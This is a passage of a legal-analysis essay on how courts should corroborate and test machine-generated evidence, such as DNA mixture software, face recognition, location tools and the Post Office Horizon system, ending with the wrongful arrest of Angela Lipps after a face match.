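A murder case in New York tested whether a second machine is a better check on a machine's result than human reviewers, who may tend to repeat the first machine's errors. In October 2011, a 12-year-old boy was strangled in his home in Potsdam. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. Roth recounts that they cleared another of her former boyfriends, a deputy sheriff who had been violent towards her, because a video showed him walking a dog several blocks away minutes before the attack.

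The police collected dozens of DNA samples. According to the trial judge's *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016), the laboratory could exclude Hillary from every sample in the apartment that allowed a comparison, except a mixture from under the boy's fingernails. That sample contained too little information to include or exclude him.

In 2013 the investigators turned to Cybergenetics and its program TrueAllele. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, reported in 2014 that the program had found "no statistical support for a match" with Hillary. The prosecution still charged Hillary with murder that year.

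In November 2015 a prosecutor helping with the case emailed John Buckleton, one of the developers of the rival program STRmix. The prosecutor described the killing, said the DNA appeared consistent with the defendant, and asked for a statistical weight. There is no evidence that this affected Buckleton's analysis, but this kind of information influenced examiners in the experiments.

Buckleton ran the police laboratory's data through STRmix and obtained a likelihood ratio of 526,000, or at least 335,000 after allowing for uncertainty. *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, the STRmix developers' account of the ruling, defends this result. The boy had contributed about 100 times as much DNA as the second person. Across three tests of the sample, 11 alleles, or DNA variants, corresponded to Hillary's, and no allele was unexplained.

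Cybergenetics' *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) gives the opposing view. A DNA test produces a chart of peaks, and analysts may discard peaks below a chosen height because they could be noise. Buckleton used a threshold of 50 units. Perlin argued that peaks between 30 and 50 units could help clear Hillary, and that STRmix itself would have excluded him at a threshold of 30. STRmix's developers reply that the police laboratory had validated the threshold of 50. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, and the judge's order did not settle it.

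Buckleton assumed that no stray DNA had entered the sample, because the laboratory had not measured how often this happened. According to Catena, assuming a rate above zero would have helped the defendant.

Although scientists generally accepted STRmix, Catena excluded its result in August 2016 because the police laboratory had not validated the program for its own samples. He refused to reopen the matter in September, and Hillary was acquitted later that month.

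The prosecution had a second statistic that also pointed to Hillary. Buckleton put the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person's DNA would fit the profile, at 1 in 39 million. Both statistics used the same sample and laboratory data, and the same expert had prepared them for the prosecution, so neither independently confirmed the other. Buckleton himself said that the random match probability overstated the evidence when some of a person's DNA might be missing from the sample, as it might be here. Catena excluded this figure as well.

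Agreement between TrueAllele and STRmix would have been better but still limited support. Both programs analysed data from the same sample, so neither could have detected a mix-up before the data reached them. Even if both had found Hillary's DNA, they could not have shown how it got there, and he had briefly lived with the boy.

It also matters that the prosecution in *Hillary* sought a second program after the first had given it nothing useful. If lawyers keep trying programs until one supports them and then report only that result, it is much weaker evidence than it seems. The court in *Hillary* at least knew about both results.

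### When two machines agree

Ubertis defends the use of several systems with the engineering principle of redundancy. He argues that if different systems reach the same result, each becomes more reliable. In a footnote, he adds a condition from Giuseppe Contissa, Giulia Lasagni and Giovanni Sartor, who think different producers should design and develop the systems. They compare this to aviation, where duplicate equipment is a standard way to reduce accidents.

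The argument works well if the systems' errors are independent. Suppose the police in the invented example run a second face search with the same accuracy, and it also matches the man. If the errors are independent, the probability that he is the thief rises from 8 to 99.99 per cent. But if the second system repeats half of the first one's false matches, the probability rises to only about 14 per cent. Even if it repeats just 1 in 100 of them, the probability is 89 per cent, which leaves an 11 per cent chance that he is innocent.

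Using systems from different developers reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it. Two developers may train their face recognition systems on the same public photographs or use similar methods. Both systems may also be given the same blurred image, taken at an angle that makes the thief's nose look broader than it is. With DNA programs, an analyst may enter two contributors into both when the mixture came from three. In *Hillary*, the choice of peaks may have mattered more than the choice of program. If Perlin was right, two runs of STRmix with different thresholds would have produced contradictory results.

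A court could therefore ask how often the systems make the same mistake. Testers could run both on many images of people who are not in the database and count how often both wrongly match an image to the same person. Two systems that each make errors in 1 per cent of those searches could always fail together or never do so. Their producers could advertise the same accuracy either way, and only the joint test would show the difference. The test should use images as poor as those in real cases, because poor images are likely to cause errors in both systems.

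Ubertis suggests that a judge might use none of the results if they diverge. This is a sensible warning, but judges should not discard diverging results automatically. One program may be inconclusive because it is less sensitive, and a weak program's result should not always cancel a better one's. The judge should first ask the experts why the results differ. In *Hillary*, the answer involves the threshold, a choice that both sides' experts could explain and dispute. If the experts cannot explain the difference, a criminal court has good reason not to convict on either result.

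### Hiding the machine's answer

Blinding, which means hiding the machine's answer from the people checking it, can make their checks more independent. Stewart and Kukucka recommend linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners never see irrelevant information and see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible. For face searches, that would mean removing criminal records, hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the candidates. The reviewer could see the scores after recording a decision, but would have to document any change to it. A qualified colleague who does not know the decision would then repeat the comparison.

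Fingerprint laboratories already do some of this. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a unit whose examiners analyse the crime-scene mark before they see any print from the database, because they might otherwise work backwards from the clearer print and find features in the mark that are not there. The examiners do not see names, and the unit is considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list. Dror and Wertheim's results support shuffling more than removing scores, since the order of the list affected examiners and the scores did not.

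Some critics of blinding argue that context makes examiners more accurate, which may be true of their conclusions. If most confessions are true, an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed and leans towards a match will often be right. But her report then partly reflects the confession, so a judge who treats the two as separate evidence counts the confession twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Bill Thompson in which examiners who require less similarity to declare a match because of irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

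The same reasoning applies to computer rankings. They contain real information, and a reviewer who follows them may make fewer mistakes overall. A court can benefit from both the software's result and the examiner's judgement if the two are produced separately. A 2018 study by an American government institute and three universities, including UNSW Sydney, found that combining human and computer judgements of faces gave the most accurate results (UNSW Sydney, 2018). Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the two, so that the examiner would not need to know the software's result. By contrast, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that results appear "far from ideal" in the few experiments where people work directly with the software.

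Blinding is harder when a colleague repeats the check. If a police unit asks for a second opinion only after a reviewer has found a match, the colleague knows the first answer without being told. The Dutch CATCH procedure, which brings in two more experts only if the first sees a match, could have this weakness. A unit could avoid it by also sending the experts some rejected candidates and some faces it knows do not match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding known innocents to candidate lists, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Choosing one of them would certainly be a mistake, so this would also help to measure error rates.

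A blind line-up, in which the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect, prevents the officer from giving hints, but it is still unfair to an innocent man whom the software selected because he resembles the thief. To reduce that problem, the police could use fillers who resemble the thief's image as closely as the suspect does, perhaps other high-scoring candidates whom they have already ruled out. But witnesses would then find it harder to pick a guilty suspect. If they picked a guilty suspect 40 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 4, which is less than 6 but much better than 1.2. These figures are invented too, and the police would need to test such line-ups before relying on them. As Amendola (2026) observes in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, police practice on line-ups has not always followed the research,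 so the police may also be slow to adopt them.

Evidence that existed before the search is safer to use. If the witness told the police on the day of the theft that the thief had a tattoo on his hand, the match cannot have influenced her. The tattoo is especially helpful if the camera did not show it. A description of his beard or the shape of his face is less helpful, because a lookalike would probably fit it too.

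### Removing the match from the file

A judge can use a removal test to check whether the evidence in a finished case file is independent, which blinding cannot show. She sets aside the match and everything it led to, then sees what evidence still connects the person to the offence. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes a similar test for police considering an arrest. It describes a 2024 court settlement in Detroit under which officers may not base a line-up on a match alone, or seek an arrest warrant with only a match and the resulting line-up identification. Detectives must document other reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

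The test works well for contaminated line-ups. In the invented example, removing the match also removes the witness's pick and the opinion of the officer who compared the photographs. If nothing else connects the man to the theft, these three items count as only one piece of evidence.

Applied literally, however, the test removes too much evidence. It would remove the man's phone records, because the police looked them up only because of the match. It would also remove a stolen watch that officers found in his wardrobe, although looking like the thief does not make an innocent man more likely to have the watch. The judge should therefore remove evidence that the match could have made misleading, and keep evidence that it only helped the police find. Whether officers had the legal right to search the wardrobe is a separate question.

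She should be cautious even with the evidence she keeps. Suppose detectives check 20 aspects of an innocent man's life, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking suspicious by coincidence. If the coincidences are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one aspect will look suspicious. If the file contains only that result and leaves out the other checks, the result will look much stronger than it is.

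Passing the test also does not mean that the case is strong. Without the match, the phone records in the example would give a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, because many other people in the database could also have been near the shop. With the match, the probability is 99 per cent. If the remaining evidence had to prove guilt by itself, the match would be unnecessary. The judge should use the test to decide which evidence is independent, then consider how strong that evidence and the match are together.

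To do this, she needs a file that records when the search took place, which photographs the software returned, what officers told each witness, and which checks found nothing. She also needs a measured rate of false matches for the software, because the 90,000 in the example came from an assumed rate.

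## What can corroboration do for a result that nobody can check?

A result is independently verifiable if someone other than its producer can test it. Most machine outputs can be tested in some way, but many cannot be put to the test that matters most in a particular case. For example, a judge may need to know the software's rate of false matches, and sometimes nobody outside the company that sells it knows that rate.

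### Four ways to check a result

Outsiders can check a machine's result in four ways:

- by running the same data through the same program again;
- by measuring how often the program errs in cases where they already know the answer;
- by inspecting the program's code and the data behind it;
- by checking the fact it asserts through other evidence.

A border case that Roth describes shows how these differ. In 2003 American officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the country. He said he was still in Mexico when he was arrested. An officer had read the coordinates from a GPS device and typed them into Google Earth, which placed a marker just north of the border. Anyone can type in the same coordinates and see the same marker, but that would not reveal a faulty GPS reading. Testing the device at places with known coordinates would show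 how often it errs and by how much, and examining its code might explain why. Neither would show where he was standing that day, but the officers' testimony that they knew the area and believed they were north of the border is evidence of where he was.

The four checks apply differently to the three kinds of output:

| Check | Face match | DNA likelihood ratio | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the computation | Needs the same image, database and software version | Needs the laboratory's data; results vary slightly between runs | Needs the person's data and the tool's weights |
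| Measure error rates | Search for people whose identity the testers know | Analyse mixtures made from known people's DNA | Follow released people and count who reoffends |
| Inspect code and data | Rarely explains why a neural network matched two faces | Can reveal wrong formulas or undisclosed rules | Easy for a simple points system, if the vendor allows it |
| Check the asserted fact | Find out where the person was | No true ratio exists to compare it with | Impossible before the event |

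A detective can test a face match without knowing anything about the software. If a colleague's video shows the matched man at work 200 kilometres from the shop during the theft, the match is wrong. Evidence that he was in the shop is less conclusive, because other customers were there too.

A likelihood ratio is harder to test because it depends on the two hypotheses, the statistical model and the analyst's settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in its review of DNA-mixture methods that there is no single correct ratio for a sample. Evidence that the suspect handled the knife supports the claim that his DNA is on it, but cannot show whether the ratio should have been 10,000 or 100.

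Testers can still find out whether a program's ratios are too high on average. Among people who did not contribute to a mixture, each possible result occurs with the probability in the lower half of the ratio, so that probability cancels out:

average ratio for non-contributors = sum of P(data if not a contributor) × P(data if a contributor) ÷ P(data if not a contributor) = sum of P(data if a contributor) = 1

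If likelihood ratios for non-contributors average 1, at most 1 non-contributor in 10,000 should receive a ratio of 10,000 or more. If a laboratory tests 1,000 known non-contributors and five receive ratios that high, the program is almost certainly overstating the evidence. The test can help assess the program's ratios for similar samples, but it cannot show that the ratio in a particular case is correct.

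Nobody can check a risk score before the event it predicts. In the earlier example, about 17 per cent of the people flagged by the tool would reoffend. If a judge releases one of them, that person will either reoffend or not, and neither outcome shows that 17 per cent was the wrong figure for them. If the judge detains them, nobody can observe whether they would have reoffended if released. Researchers can check the scores of released people as a group, but judges may have released those people for reasons the tool ignores, such as a supportive family, so the results may not hold for the people who were detained.

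### The dilemma

Suppose a judge has some other evidence and an output that has passed none of the four checks. Requiring corroboration then leads to a dilemma:

1. The other evidence is either sufficient for the decision or it is not.
2. If it is sufficient, the judge would reach the same decision without the output.
3. If it is not sufficient, the output makes up the difference.
4. Nobody can justify giving weight to an output that has passed no check.
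5. Therefore the output is either unnecessary or makes a difference that nobody can justify.

The second premise concerns only the final decision, and by then an output may already have been useful as an investigative lead. The third premise describes an ordinary situation, since courts often convict on several pieces of evidence that would each be too weak alone, and each piece then supplies part of what the others lack. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise.

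Corroborating evidence can make a match likely to be right without showing how much the match itself adds to the case. If phone records make it 90 per cent likely that the matched man is the thief, the match is also 90 per cent likely to be right, but only because of the phone records. To go above 90 per cent, the judge needs to know how much less often the software matches innocent people than guilty ones. She cannot learn this from its agreement with the phone records in one case, because software that matched everybody would have agreed with them too.

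The best reply is that a measured error rate can justify giving a result limited weight, even if nobody understands how the program reached it. Suppose the other evidence leaves an even chance that a suspect is the thief, and software then matches his photograph to the thief's image. Independent testers have found that the software recognises the right person 90 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 1 per cent of innocent people. A match is therefore 90 times as likely if he is the thief as if he is innocent (a likelihood ratio of 90), which raises the probability that he is the thief to about 99 per cent.

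A small test justifies giving the result less weight. If the testers tried only 20 innocent people and found no false matches, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. On that cautious assumption, the ratio is about 6.5 and the probability about 87 per cent. With 100 innocent people and no false matches, the rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 30 and a probability of about 97 per cent. A court can thus base the weight it gives the result on what the testers have established.

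This reply answers the dilemma only if the tests resemble the case. If the 1 per cent came from tests on sharp passport photographs and the software wrongly matches 30 per cent of people in dark shop footage, the ratio falls from 90 to 3 and the probability to 75 per cent. For the same reason, the judge in *Hillary* wanted the program validated by the laboratory whose samples it was analysing. DNA programs have been tested, but not on every kind of mixture. In 2016 President Obama's council of scientific advisers found that the evidence supported using them on mixtures of up to three people if the minor contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. It called for more studies of other mixtures, and wanted more of them done by researchers with no stake in the software.

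The reply also fails if only the vendor knows the error rate. The vendor has a financial reason to report a low figure and may have tested easy cases or left out failures, so a court that uses the figure is trusting the vendor's word rather than a measurement.

### Who may read the code?

Defendants who doubt a vendor's tests have often asked for the vendor's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Vendors usually reply that the code is a trade secret. Two American appeal courts reached different results about TrueAllele, the Cybergenetics program from the *Hillary* case.

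In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to items police recovered after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted an expert to review the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough for trial. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection on strict terms, including a million dollars in liability if the material leaked. Its founder, Perlin, said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He argued that validation studies were a better test.

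The appeal court ordered disclosure of the code and development records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. It thought studies of the program's results could not replace an independent review of the software, partly because reviews of other DNA programs had uncovered problems.

New York City's medical examiner developed a DNA analysis program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. After a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered disclosure of its code in 2016, a defence expert found that it discarded some of the DNA data under certain conditions. The published descriptions had not mentioned this. The medical examiner's office defended the function and denied that it had affected the reliability of the results. But someone reading the code may find such a function even if a validation study misses it because few of the study's samples trigger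 it.

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction even though the defence had never seen TrueAllele's code. John Wakefield's lawyers argued that without the code, nobody could establish that scientists accepted the program. The court disagreed, relying on validation studies and specialists' acceptance of the program. It also rejected the argument that the code was a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront, and noted that Perlin had testified and answered questions.

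The decisions are easier to reconcile if courts ask what each check can establish. Validation is better than code inspection at showing how often a program errs, since even perfect code may apply a poor statistical model, but inspection is better at finding faults that rarely appear. Access to the code may therefore matter little to a defendant whose sample resembles those in independent studies, but a great deal to one whose sample is unusual.

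Trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing both code review and testing. A protective order can stop an expert from passing the code to a competitor, and testers can measure errors using a copy of the program without seeing its code. Roth proposes that defendants should be able to run a program before trial with different inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. A defence lawyer could then find out whether a DNA likelihood ratio falls sharply when the analyst assumes one more contributor. Roth would also require disclosure of source code where it is necessary for meaningful scrutiny, and would give the defence a machine's earlier results, as with a human witness's earlier statements.

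### Locations and messages

Cybercheck raised more basic doubts than TrueAllele. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, claimed that the program could work out where someone's devices had been on a past date by searching publicly available information online. Prosecutors in several American states used its reports in serious cases, including murders. A report might place a suspect's "cyber profile" near a shooting, but defence lawyers complained that they could not find or examine the data behind it.

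The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that Cybercheck was more than 90 per cent accurate. Defence experts could not test the figure. NBC News reported in 2024 that an Ohio judge had excluded Cybercheck evidence because Mosher would not disclose the method. A New York judge initially admitted such evidence but later barred it because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or widely accepted.

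The fourth check can be applied to a claim that a man was on a particular street, because camera footage or phone company records may confirm or refute it. If they confirm it, the prosecution can present that evidence to the jury and leave Cybercheck out. If no such evidence exists, the jury has only the assurance of Cybercheck's maker that the program works.

Turkish courts relied on a more conventional digital source, data from the servers of the encrypted messaging app ByLock. The authorities regarded the app as a tool of the movement they blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. In *Yalçınkaya*, a court had sentenced a teacher to more than six years in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because it found that he had used ByLock. He denied using it and asked for the raw data and an independent examination.

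The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the prosecution could use electronic evidence of this kind, and did not find that the data about him were wrong. But the Turkish courts had neither given him the raw data nor explained why they refused. The European Court held that he still had an interest in the data used to produce the reports in the file, even though he had access to those reports. There was a concrete reason to check the data, because Turkish prosecutors had announced in 2017 that other apps had redirected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users' knowledge.

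The Turkish courts also had corroborating evidence. The teacher had an account at a bank linked to the movement and belonged to a trade union and an association with similar links. These activities were lawful at the time, and many people who had never opened ByLock did the same things. The evidence could support a claim that he sympathised with the movement, but it was little help in deciding whether he had used the app.

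### When a match has no reason

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered opaque matches in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law lets national authorities compare passengers' booking data with databases and with criteria set in advance. A person must review each match before the authorities act on it. The Court cited figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that individual review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening to be false matches.

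This is evidence that human reviewers can reject many results. However, the figures include only the errors that reviewers noticed, and because the base rate is so low, most matches would be false even if the system were quite accurate.

The Court also ruled that authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had produced a particular match. The passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy, since neither he nor a court could examine the grounds for treating him as suspicious. Measuring the error rate would not solve that problem, because a passenger who learns that one match in six is correct still does not know what to dispute in his own case.

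The remark concerned screening that can lead to further checks, not proof at a criminal trial. Its reasoning is at least as strong at trial, where more is at stake, but a defendant can attack the asserted fact directly. A passenger whom software has flagged as a possible risk can't do this, because there is no specific event to deny. If face-recognition software wrongly matches a man, he can prove that he was at work, even if nobody can explain the match.

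### The missing money at the Post Office

The clearest example of failed corroboration is Horizon, an accounting system that used neither AI nor probabilities. Fujitsu supplied it to the British Post Office. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the Post Office's branches. When Horizon showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the loss. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

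An auditor's count of the cash at a branch was only a partial check on a shortfall. The shortfall was Horizon's figure for the cash that should have been there minus the cash that was there, and the count tested only the second amount. If Horizon had recorded a transaction twice, an honest and accurate auditor would still have confirmed the shortfall.

Some sub-postmasters created further evidence against themselves. They had to declare that their cash matched Horizon's figures before they could start a new accounting period. Those who signed when the two didn't match, and who couldn't explain why, gave prosecutors a false account. Some later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft. The case file might then contain Horizon's figures, an audit, a false declaration and a guilty plea, all resulting from the same error.

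English law made the software harder to challenge. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) explain in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission thought this requirement unnecessary, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, a presumption they had previously applied to mechanical instruments.

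The Law Commission expected that a defendant would need only a little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that courts would not convict someone who could not challenge the system. But, as Lawal and colleagues explain, the evidence of faults was in logs and code that defendants could not obtain or afford to have examined. Only the claimants in a large civil action, *Bates v Post Office*, could pay for enough expert scrutiny. In his 2019 judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that defects in Horizon could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts.

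When the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it asked whether Horizon's reliability had been essential to the prosecution and whether there was independent evidence of an actual loss. It quashed 39 and upheld three. This is a sensible version of the removal test because it looks for evidence from outside Horizon that money was missing. Parliament went further in 2024 and passed a statute quashing the remaining Horizon convictions as a class.

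The argument has resumed over Capture, an earlier accounting program used in Post Office branches. The Post Office is opposing appeals against Capture convictions, arguing that there seems to be evidence unrelated to the software, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026). Critics have told the Post Office that there is a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe. Evidence unrelated to Capture could justify a conviction only if it showed that money was missing, and the judges should ask whether Capture's figures led anyone to produce it.

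### Reform in Britain and the United States

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked whether to change the presumption. The government linked the call to the wrongful Horizon convictions. In September 2026 the ministry still listed it as closed, with no published outcome apparent, so the presumption seems to remain in force. An article in the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls reform urgent and points to a software fault in the courts service itself that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

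Lawal and colleagues want the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that software evidence is reliable. They would require vendors and police to disclose known errors, updates, logs and any remote access, and would have independent bodies certify complex systems. Courts would scrutinise complex probabilistic systems most and regulated rule-based devices least. This would spare prosecutors from calling an expert about every timestamp, but the levels of scrutiny need to be set carefully. A court that thought only probabilistic software was risky might have given too little scrutiny to Horizon, which made no predictions.

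In the United States, experts who rely on software already have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. But when no expert testifies, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Jeffrey Bellin gives this example in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

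A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to such outputs. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives another example, a face-recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The committee's revised draft of the rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the opponent.

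The draft's explanatory note covers three of the four checks. Judges should consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether tests covered sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, but may admit it if validation studies show a low error rate. The note does not list corroboration, which makes sense for a rule about reliability, because other evidence of guilt cannot show that a method works.

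The proposal has divided lawyers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department voted against publishing the rule and, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, argued that existing rules already cover the evidence. Other lawyers warned that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports concern that the cost of experts would favour wealthy parties. Vendors are another obstacle because, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), they are reluctant to reveal the training data and validation studies that a reliability hearing would probably require.

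In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before seeking comments on the revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

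Even if the rule took effect, it would leave out much of what machines do in criminal cases. An expert normally presents DNA ratios, so Rule 702 already governs them. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to warrants, bail or sentencing, which is where judges see face matches and risk scores. The revised draft covers only AI systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably also leave out an accounting system like Horizon.

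Other proposals focus on access and testing. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano first introduced in Congress in 2019, would stop vendors from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from defendants in federal cases. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set testing standards. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes an Ontario committee's proposal for disclosure of AI systems and their training methods, but the proposal covers only civil cases, which don't carry prison sentences.

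### Exclude the result, or give it less weight?

Until such reforms arrive, a judge who receives an unverifiable output can exclude it or admit it and give it less weight. Giving it less weight fits better with the free evaluation of evidence and preserves information, because a program may be accurate even though nobody has proved it. Roth opposes a broad ban on risky machine evidence, partly because courts began using machines to avoid the weaknesses of human witnesses. She prefers to give juries the context they need to assess a result. Lawal and colleagues argue instead that courts need consistent tests of reliability before they admit a result, because nobody can control how much weight jurors will give it once they have heard it.

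The difficulty with reduced weight is deciding how far to reduce it. Suppose the vendor claims the error rates used earlier, 90 per cent correct matches and 1 per cent false ones, which give a likelihood ratio of 90. The judge thinks there is an even chance that the claim is true. Otherwise she assumes that the software is worthless and matches half of all people, guilty or innocent. She might expect the ratio to fall by half, to about 45. In fact it falls below 3:

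(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70 ÷ 0.255 = 2.7

Even if she thinks the software has only a 1 in 10 chance of being worthless, the ratio is about 15. It would be higher if worthless software rarely matched anybody, but she does not know whether that is true. A judge or juror who merely "takes the result with caution" will probably give it much more weight than these figures justify.

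Excluding untested results avoids the guess. It also gives vendors a reason to let outsiders test their software, and gives police forces a reason to buy from vendors that do. If courts only give untested results less weight, a vendor can keep its method secret and its results can still help to convict people.

The main drawback of exclusion is that it can keep out sound evidence, but the police can often recover some of it. They can use an untested location report as a lead, find camera footage that confirms or refutes it, and offer the footage at trial. This works for claims about specific events, such as a face match or a Cybercheck location, but not for a DNA ratio, because no footage could show the correct number. For DNA programs, the main alternative to exclusion is therefore independent validation on comparable mixtures.

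The better policy is to exclude the prosecution's results at trial unless outsiders have measured the program's errors under similar conditions. Judges can then give the results the weight that those tests support. Defendants should not have to meet the same requirement. An untested match to someone else may raise a reasonable doubt even with a likelihood ratio of 3, and a court that excluded it could convict a defendant because a vendor had refused to cooperate with testing.

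A judge deciding bail has to make a prediction whether or not she sees a score. If she excludes an unvalidated score, she will rely on her own estimate or the prosecutor's recommendation, which may also be untested. Excluding the score is still reasonable if it predicts no better than they do, but a court can find that out only by recording all three predictions and tracking what happens to the people it releases.

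## Why have human checks failed to stop wrongful arrests after face matches?

Excluding untested results at trial does nothing for a person whom the police arrest after a face match and release before any trial. American lawyers and reporters have documented a number of such arrests. In several of them, the prosecution dropped the case once somebody checked where the suspect had been at the time. By then, up to six people had already had a chance to stop it:

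1. The officer who runs the search should check that the image is good enough, and should pass on the result as a possible candidate.
2. The detective should compare the candidate with the image and look for evidence that it is someone else.
3. A witness who views a line-up should pick the culprit from memory, or nobody.
4. The detective who applies for an arrest warrant should swear to the facts on both sides.
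5. The prosecutor, where one reviews the application, should check that the evidence is sufficient.
6. The judge should decide whether the facts amount to probable cause, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires for a warrant.

Probable cause requires far less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts describe it as a fair probability and decline to put a number on it.

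If six people each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a false match, fewer than 2 per cent of false matches would get past all of them. But if each person relied on the previous person's summary, they could all miss the same false matches, and half would get through.

### Angela Lipps and the second look

In 2025 a woman with a fake military ID withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search and sent the result to Fargo police. It pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with her driving licence and social media photographs. The Western Journal's *AI Algorithms Lead to Series of False Arrests*, an opinion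 article, quotes his conclusion that she matched the thief in "facial features, body type and hairstyle and color".

US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025. Reports of her time in jail range from four months to nearly six. The dates in two Particle.news summaries, *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* and *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*, add up to 163 days, with 108 in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota after the county jail booked her on 30 October. Nobody interviewed her properly until 19 December. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December.

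Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, maintains that his detectives had probable cause and took steps beyond the match, and he points out that prosecutors reviewed the case. He also says that nobody told his department until 5 December that Lipps was in custody, and that he would not have allowed the use of West Fargo's software. Prosecutors can refile the charges if they find more evidence. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million, and no court has yet ruled on her claims.

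The detective's comparison could add little to the match, because the software had already selected Lipps for her facial resemblance to the thief, and many women share a body type and hairstyle. Asking where she had been would have been a much better check, since a lookalike has no particular reason to have been in Fargo. Once Lipps was in a Tennessee jail, the courts there were unlikely to help, because a state that receives an extradition request does not normally reconsider whether the requesting state had probable cause.

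Even a correct face match can lead police to arrest the wrong person. In The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), a supermarket assistant manager named Nick describes his arrest in Jacksonville, Florida. Someone had sent photographs of him, taken from the internet, to an undercover officer who was posing as a child. Police ran face recognition on the photographs and correctly identified Nick. Any number of people comparing the faces would have confirmed the match, but the police needed to find out who had sent the pictures. Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, the youngest of whom was seven months old.

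Lipps's lawyers allege that the photograph behind the match was connected to a fake ID and was not a confirmed image of the thief, according to Wendela in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. They also say that no witness at the banks had identified her.

### Jalil Richardson and the line-up

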